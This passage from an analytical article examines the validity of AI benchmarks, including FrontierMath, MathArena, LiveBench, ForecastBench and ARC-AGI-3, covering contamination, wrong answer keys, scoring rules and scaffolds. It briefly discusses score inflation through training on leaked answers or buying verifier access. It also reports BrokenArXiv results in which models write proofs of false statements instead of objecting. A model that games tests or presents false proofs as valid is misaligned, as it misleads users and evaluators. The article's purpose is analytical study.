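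Scores rose sharply with the new version. Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The corrections alone could barely account for this. If the same two problems were public then as now, the old version had 48 private problems, and a score of 35% is about 17 of them. If GPT-5.5 solved those 17 again and all 12 repaired problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%. The two scores come from different reports, so differences in settings or luck may also have contributed.

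Epoch AI found that the models' rankings stayed much the same. A wrong answer key usually penalises every model. If 42% of keys are wrong and no model matches any of them, a model that can solve 88% of the problems with correct keys scores 51%, and one that can solve 56% scores 32%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 32 points to 19, and chance can more easily reverse a smaller gap when there are only a few dozen problems. On HLE, too, all the models in the table above keep their places after the repairs.

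This supports Hardt's view that rankings can be sound even when scores are not. But the rankings would not be sound if one developer had trained on the stored answers. Land and Bikel's check counts how often a model agrees with wrong answer keys. Applying it to the problems that Epoch AI corrected could show whether OpenAI's access had influenced its results.

### Finding wrong keys with models

The easiest way to look for wrong answer keys is to find questions on which models agree with each other but not with the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested how well this works in a preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On 69 of these, all twelve models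 chose the same option, and it differed from the key.

The key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. An earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had already caught 34 of the errors, so 29 were new. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

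Checking for answer keys that the models unanimously oppose gives few false alarms but misses many errors. Of 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34, so this method would have missed the other 51 (60%).

It may also give more false alarms on harder questions. MMLU is easy for current models, and when twelve of them agree on an easy question, they are usually right. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) studied weaker models on difficult medical questions. In one version of the experiment, AI agents that answered separately were unanimous 72% of the time, and 80% of their unanimous answers were right. After the agents discussed the questions, they were unanimous 95% of the time, but only 73% of their unanimous answers were right.

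Using models from several companies offers less protection than it appears to. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had the most similar errors of any two different models, more similar than those of two sizes of Qwen.

These shared errors make it risky to let the models being tested help correct the test. If models and auditors make the same mistake, they may replace a correct answer key with a wrong one, and every model that shares the mistake then gains a point. A search that starts from questions where models disagree with the key also misses any wrong key that the models match. Both biases raise scores, and neither is visible in the corrected scores.

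But without models' help, errors that human reviewers had missed would have remained in two fifths of FrontierMath's problems. The sensible approach is to have models flag suspect questions and people judge them without knowing which answers the models prefer. The auditors should also check some questions that the models got right. *From Small to Large* did this and did not show its auditor the answers, although both its auditor and the models it tested were language models. The Alibaba team left final decisions to human experts, but Alibaba makes two of the models the team tested, so a group with no model on the leaderboard would be a better judge.

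### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has no answer key because it consists of unsolved problems that mathematicians had seriously tried to solve. Three mathematicians on its editorial board reviewed the proposals. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even a problem in the lowest of the four grades of importance, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have tried and failed to solve it. The benchmark had 50 problems by the end of July 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the work.

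Each problem comes with a *verifier*, a program that checks a proposed solution without knowing one in advance. This works for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Searching every possible grid is infeasible, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a moment. Some verifiers provide only strong numerical evidence, not proof, and a mathematician confirms a solution before Epoch AI counts it.

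The first AI solution came in March 2026, to a 2019 conjecture about networks called hypergraphs. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* quotes the problem's author, who expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. But Epoch AI removed the problem in July because it decided the problem was not notable enough.

In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to three people and Claude. The day before, it had marked another well-known problem as solved by humans. That problem asks for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M23. The people who solved it had used AI so heavily that one of them thought it practically impossible to say who had contributed what. Cases like this led Epoch AI to add a third label in September, "human + AI", which it has since applied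 to several problems.

The answer to an unsolved problem can't leak, so contamination can't explain the first solution. That protection ends once someone publishes a solution, which is why Epoch AI retires solved problems. Developers can still gain an advantage by buying access to the verifiers from Epoch AI, though only OpenAI has done so far. A company with access to a verifier can generate thousands of attempts and immediately learn whether any of them works, even though the verifier doesn't contain the solution.

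This protection makes the results sparse and hard to compare. Epoch AI gives no percentage scores, because the set shrinks whenever someone solves a problem. Solutions can also differ in importance, from a modest result to a breakthrough. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect mathematician would fail some of them. The verifiers also need maintenance, and in July Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

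The problems are also an unusual sample of mathematics. They lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and they ask for a concrete object or a procedure because a program can't easily check a general argument in prose. Epoch AI admits that AI may be especially well suited to problems of this kind.

### What a high score shows about research

Humanity's Last Exam says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Whoever writes a closed question has already done much of a researcher's work by finding a question worth asking and making sure that it has an answer. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit without a proof.

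Tests that remove some of this help have produced lower scores. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. That same month, the best model got six or seven out of ten on First Proof, a set of research-level problems described in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). In September, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems from the list associated with Paul Erdős. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

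AI can solve some research problems despite these low percentages. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model, and that 63% of these were full solutions. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed, which is compatible with two out of 68 on the Erdős test, given how few problems that test has. In November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A success rate of a few per cent can matter a great deal when a model can attempt thousands of problems and a computer can check the results.

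High scores on FrontierMath came a few months before this run of discoveries, so the test was probably measuring some of the right skills. But the scores didn't indicate which open problems would be solved or how much human direction that would take. To establish criterion validity, someone would have to show that models with higher FrontierMath scores go on to solve more open problems under equal conditions. The Erdős test provides equal conditions, but four of its five systems scored zero, so it can't yet show a relationship. It also doesn't test the research that comes before a problem is posed. Epoch AI observed in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that nobody can tell in advance which of its open problems, if any, would require a new theory.

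## Questions newer than the model: MathArena, LiveBench and ForecastBench

Unsolved problems have no known answers to leak, but models have solved too few of them to be ranked this way. Questions first published after a model's training data ends offer similar protection, because the model can't have memorised the answers.

Three benchmarks test models on questions newer than the models themselves. MathArena uses problems from new mathematics competitions and papers, LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, and ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet. Their makers can publish the questions after each round for outsiders to inspect, which a private test set doesn't allow.

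Whether a question is new depends on the model. A problem from February 2026 is new to a model trained on data up to January, but it may be in the training data of one released in April.

### New competition problems: MathArena

Mathematics competitions publish original, carefully checked problems every year. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, turned them into a benchmark. For contests with short answers, the team works as follows:

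1. Copy the problems from the official source and check them by hand for mistakes.
2. Within hours or days of the contest, give every problem to each model four times and average the results.
3. Have a program extract the final answer and test whether it is mathematically equivalent to the official one.
4. Have a language model mark the answer as well, and have a person settle any disagreement.

MathArena's leaderboard flags every model released after the contest. For contests that require proofs, two people independently grade each solution without knowing which model wrote it. MathArena gets its problems from the contests' organisers, so it doesn't need to offer prizes for questions, as Humanity's Last Exam did.

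New problems have not prevented saturation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 editions of both AIME and HMMT, a harder tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. GPT-5.5 came out in April, two months after those contests, so these scores are not strictly free of contamination. On the proof-based USA Mathematical Olympiad, the best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5%, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest.

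The team therefore added questions from new research papers. For a set called ArXivMath, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the abstracts of the previous month's papers and writes about 200 questions, each with a single checkable answer. Automated checks remove questions that make no sense without the paper, and people review the rest. About 30 remain each month, and GPT-5.5 answers 74% of them correctly. ArXivLean, which requires computer-checked proofs of new theorems, gets new problems every three months. GPT-5.5 solves only 17% of them.

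MathArena also has a set of especially hard competition problems called Apex. The problem of filtered errors came up again here, because the team kept only problems that leading models could not solve. At a late stage the set had 24 problems, and closer checking showed that 12 were faulty.

### Comparing scores on old and new questions

Evaluators can also use questions with known release dates to measure contamination, as in the Codeforces test of GPT-4. They compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends.

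Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which is widely available online, with their scores on AIME 2025. One exam may have been harder than the other, so they also compared the models with each year's human contestants. If the exams differ only in difficulty, a model that matches a student at the 90th percentile on the 2025 exam should also match one at the 90th percentile on the 2024 exam.

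Many models did better than this on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which came out between the two contests, scored 33.3% on AIME 2025 and beat its expected 2024 score by about 40 points. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data.

Comparing models' scores with people's corrects for difficulty only if both find the same problems hard. Across the four short-answer contests of 2025, the models averaged 68.6% on number theory and 48.8% on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. An exam with more number theory and less combinatorics could be easier for models but no easier for students, and the models' higher scores would look like contamination.

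Chance can also produce a gap between years, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems. For a model that scores 80% in both years, the standard error of the difference is between 5 and 10 points, depending on how consistently it solves the same problems from run to run. So a 10-point gap for one model is weak evidence of contamination, but a 40-point gap is hard to explain without it.

A model trained before either exam makes a useful control. Suppose it scores 45% on the older exam and 40% on the newer one, while a model trained between the two exams scores 80% and 60%. The first model's 5-point gap can come only from difficulty or chance. Subtracting those 5 points from the second model's 20-point gap leaves 15 points that contamination might explain. This assumes the difference in difficulty affects weak and strong models equally, which may not be true.

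New exams can also contain questions similar to ones already online. The first question on AIME 2025 is to find the number bases *b* in which 17 divides 97, meaning that *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Balunovic and colleagues found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME questions and 1 of the 30 HMMT questions. Most of these questions were easy, and the team concluded that they did not affect the overall results.

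As a partial safeguard against this, ArXivMath has Gemini read each full paper and drop any question whose answer someone could infer from earlier work the paper cites. A question that passes may still be solvable with a familiar method, but recognising which method to use is part of mathematical ability.

### What thirty problems can show

MathArena calculates its error bars by treating each of a model's four attempts at a problem as a separate result. A score of 90% on 30 problems then has a 95% confidence interval of ±5.4 points. Dekoninck and colleagues simulated repeated tests and found that such intervals contained the model's true average about 96% of the time.

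Their simulation kept the problems fixed, so the interval covers only what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the interval would be between ±5.4 and ±10.7 points.

Rankings are more stable than this suggests. Model rankings on AIME, HMMT and a Carnegie Mellon University contest correlated at more than 0.8. But those models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the high correlation is weak evidence of which of the top few is best. With four contests combined, Balunovic and colleagues could place GPT-5 only between first and fourth. Proof contests have 6 to 12 problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues use them only to track the progress of the whole field.

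### Replacing the questions every month: LiveBench

*LiveBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that covers more subjects than MathArena: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Its questions are based on recent competitions, papers and datasets, and include harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks. Every question has an objectively correct answer or an automatic check, so no language model has to judge the replies.

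According to Jiang and colleagues, each monthly update to LiveBench replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole test turns over in roughly six months. If the oldest questions go first, a model whose training data ends three months before the test could have been trained on about half of the questions, and one whose data ends six months before it on almost none. LiveBench therefore offers the least protection against models with the most recent training data.

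Replacing questions also makes scores hard to compare over time. In August, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench Leaderboard* (2026), a third-party list, showed scores of 80.7% for GPT-5.5, 79.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78.3% for Claude Fable 5. All three ranked below o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, at 84.6%. The list probably mixes scores from different versions of the test, and o3-mini was probably tested on an easier one.

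Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores within a release are comparable. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a program for running the benchmark, lets evaluators choose a release by date. They can run old and new models on the same release, but its questions may no longer be new to the newer models. To measure progress over several years, evaluators have to keep testing a few old models on each new release and use their scores to estimate how much harder the benchmark has become.

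### Events that have not happened yet: ForecastBench

The answers to questions about future events can't leak, because they don't exist yet. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, which software generates and updates automatically. They also collected forecasts on 200 of the questions from the general public and from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

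ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates *dataset questions* from templates, using sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. *Market questions* come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. According to Epoch AI, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night and regularly selects questions for new rounds.

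Each forecast is a probability, and its *Brier score* is (p − o)². Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.20. ForecastBench converts the average into a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). Higher is better on this index, and always answering 50% scores 50.

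The scores also adjust for question difficulty, because forecasters in different rounds answer different questions. A Brier score of 0.10 is impressive on questions about close elections, but not on questions whose answers are almost certain in advance.

The main drawback is that a system doesn't appear on the main leaderboard until 50 days after it submits forecasts. A preliminary leaderboard lists it once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, but early leads can disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in April. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says its own analysis found the early rankings robust.

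### AI systems against expert forecasters

Superforecasters led ForecastBench until 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead over the best model at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. It predicted that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

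In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

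A test may find no significant difference because it has too little data. The p-value for the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate was 0.41 for Cassi AI but about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so superforecasters could still be somewhat better than those two.

The human scores also date from 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment, and the institute acknowledges that it grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

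Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter so many systems that one may eventually beat the human score by luck. If each of 20 independent entries had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. It applies less to the institute's claim of parity, which rests on similar results from several developers.

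Metaculus, a forecasting platform, allows a cleaner comparison because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Those figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be around 6 points in either direction. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points.

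The best AI systems are now roughly level with expert forecasters on these kinds of questions, though some individuals remain ahead. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the Summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the same platform. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the leading AI systems are mostly specialised and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

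### When the answer is a search away

A question can be newer than a model's training data and still have its answer online. MathArena's research questions come from public papers, so Dekoninck and colleagues don't let models search the web. This keeps the test fair but makes it less realistic, because mathematicians can let AI search when they use it for research.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, calls search arguably the most critical part of good forecasting. When a system can search, testing it on past events is risky, because it may find an article written after the outcome. Several earlier papers claimed that AI had matched superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that they tested it on questions that had already been resolved. ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet.

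Another shortcut on market questions is to copy the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices their forecasters had been shown. It found that 442 did significantly worse than repeating the price would have done. None did significantly better after a correction for the large number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median both did without the correction.

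Most entries' scores on market questions are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a program that copied the market price would have beaten them. ForecastBench could show this by listing such a program on its leaderboard. It could also withhold market prices from some entries, but a system with web access might find them anyway.

### What new questions leave untested

If questions are newer than a model's training data and the model can't look up the answers, memorising those questions can't explain a good score. But the questions may still not cover the ability someone cares about. For example, MathArena's ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv both use new papers but test different abilities. For BrokenArXiv, Gemini alters each result to make it false, such as by reversing an implication. Models are asked to prove the false statement, and they pass if they object or admit that they can't.

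| Model | ArXivMath (correct answers) | BrokenArXiv (avoiding false proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than a point apart on ArXivMath and more than 20 points apart on BrokenArXiv. A mathematician who chose between them on ArXivMath alone would miss a large difference in how far their proofs can be trusted. BrokenArXiv has a validity problem too, because asking for a proof of a false statement partly tests whether a model will contradict the user. When Dekoninck and colleagues instead asked Gemini to say whether each statement was true or false, it rejected 60.7% of the false ones.

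Test conditions can also distort scores on new questions. MathArena adds a problem every week from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and at first let models run code up to 20 times per problem. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

ForecastBench's coverage is also in dispute. *AIA Forecaster* doubts the relevance of questions about chess players' ratings. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, argues that even many market questions, such as the one about the warmest July, can be answered from databases, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data.

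Alexander wants to know whether AI's success extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A benchmark like ForecastBench can't score these directly, because only one candidate will win and nobody will observe what the market would have done if the other had won.

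## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

A model may have practised on thousands of problems similar to those in next year's mathematics olympiad, even though it can't have memorised the answers. In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that such practice undermines most tests of machine intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a known task. Go programs, for example, became superhuman at Go, but that skill didn't help them with other tasks.

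Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that neither began with relevant knowledge. Testing this requires tasks that nobody could have prepared for, and Chollet's ARC tests are the best-known attempt to provide them.

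### The first two ARC tests

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules involve only ideas that people pick up in early childhood, such as objects and simple geometry.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024, partly because entrants trained their models further on each puzzle's examples during the test. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, then scored much higher on the same puzzles.

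ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People need about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds on the first test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among its goals. The 2025 contest winner solved 24% of the private puzzles for $0.20 each, according to ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics cards for twelve hours.

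ARC Prize suspects that commercial models owe some of their success on both tests to practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles, which have been online for years, but this doesn't show how much that exposure raised its score.

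### What a player sees and can do

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the earlier puzzles with 135 small games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the rules are or what counts as winning.

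Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes solve it, and it shows the player what the controls do. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. In a game called tu93, for example, the player has to find the way through a maze while dealing with guards and moving patrols.

The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. They also checked whether one program could solve two games. If that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too alike. Random play was supposed to solve each level after the first no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

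Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which means sending them to the developers' servers, and keeps another 55 for its contest. It deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. The launch paper says the private games are harder, but ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the launch paper better.

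### Scoring by number of actions

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is any move that affects the game, while reasoning and internal tool use are free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule, which works as follows:

1. For each level, find the median number of actions, *h*, among the people who completed it. If an even number of people did, use the slower of the middle two.
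2. If the agent completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A level it doesn't complete scores 0.
3. Average the level scores within each game, weighting each by its level number. The result can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.
4. Average the game scores.

Suppose five people complete level 3 of a six-level game in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions, which makes the baseline 20. An agent that takes 30 actions scores (20/30)² ≈ 0.44 on that level. The six levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so level 3 is worth at most about 14 of the game's 100 points at human efficiency, and the agent earns about 6. If it completes no level after the third, its score for the game can't exceed (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%.

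ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The 1.15 limit lets a fast level make up for a slightly slow one without letting a lucky shortcut dominate. (The formula printed in the launch paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text beside it gives 115%.)

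To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since the agent could have earned at most 4% for that level. But agents have to complete levels in order, so one that learns slowly at first also loses the chance to score on the later levels, which carry the most weight.

### The people behind the baseline

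ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. The launch paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. ARC Prize discarded sessions in which people skipped quickly from game to game.

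About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished. ARC Prize bases its claim that people can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the claim doesn't mean that most people can solve each one. Across the 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The baseline for a level counts only people who completed it, so the baseline for the last level of that second game comes from two people.

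### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows for the semi-private games under two test conditions. The *Standard* scaffold is the same for every company's models, and a model's only record of its earlier thinking is the notes it writes in its replies. The *Provider Adapter* uses the developer's own memory features, which carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories.

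| Model | Reported (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. ARC Prize runs each test once. With 55 games, the standard error of the 11-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could be as large as 8 points, so Claude's lead in the Standard scaffold may not hold on similar games.

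Neither condition gives the model strategies for these particular games. Purpose-built scaffolds do, and they raised scores long before models could do well without them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan moves. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official one. The comparison overstates the scaffold's benefit, because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and because anyone can study the public games in advance.

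The contest is a stricter test of such systems because entrants never see the private games. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. In Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, an open model kept files of confirmed and rejected rules to consult later. Purpose-built scaffolds can therefore work on games their designers haven't seen, though the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

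### The dispute over scaffolds

ARC Prize originally kept all such help off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who designed the scaffold. In an early trial, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the designers knew did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

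That is a good argument against tailor-made strategies, but the official scaffold also lacked ordinary memory features. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. With its reasoning kept and its history summarised, it scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

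OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a 37-point gap between the two conditions in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considers this tolerable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it still maintains that a future general intelligence should succeed in the Standard scaffold.

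The Standard scores seem to depend heavily on how well a model takes notes. In that scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and only 17.5% with low reasoning. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did more of its thinking in its replies, which the scaffold kept. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting. The Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with the human testers, because people don't lose their train of thought after each move.

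### The dispute over scoring and input

ARC Prize (2026) announced the test this way: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The Decoder noted that these figures aren't on the same scale. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI estimates from the public gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. The gap at launch was still very large, but 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

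Critics also objected that the original baseline was the second-best of about ten players. ARC Prize changed it to the median in April, because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that skill alone couldn't match. This change and the new 1.15 limit together added only about half a percentage point to scores. Squaring the ratio is harder to dispute on principle, since any formula involves a choice about how much to penalise wasted moves, but it makes a low score ambiguous. An agent that solves every level in ten times the baseline number of actions would get 1% if ARC Prize let it finish, and an agent that solves only the first level of a few games might get the same score.

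Counting only actions also ignores the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize responds that actions measure how much experience a system needs, which is the focus of Chollet's definition, and it reports cost separately.

People see each frame as a coloured picture, but models receive it as text, a grid of 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize replies that the Duke result shows the format is not the obstacle, because the same model went from 0% to 97.1% with the format unchanged. This is only a partial answer, since the Duke scaffold let the model process its past observations with code, which may have helped it read the frames. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores are better evidence that a strong model can cope with the format.

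### Whether the games measure learning

Supporters mainly argue that the games test learning separately from knowledge, because the rules are new, the symbols mean nothing outside the game, and a player who wastes moves scores badly. GPT-6 Astra's notes fit this account. As it played, it invented a compact notation to record what each control did, how objects interacted and which plans it hadn't finished. Using the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games.

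Simple search can also get through many levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tested a program that mapped the states it had visited and systematically explored the rest. Without learning or a language model, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the agents built on leading language models. Counting actions is meant to penalise this approach, and ARC Prize screened the final games for levels that random play could solve. Even with these measures, completing a level is by itself weak evidence of learning.

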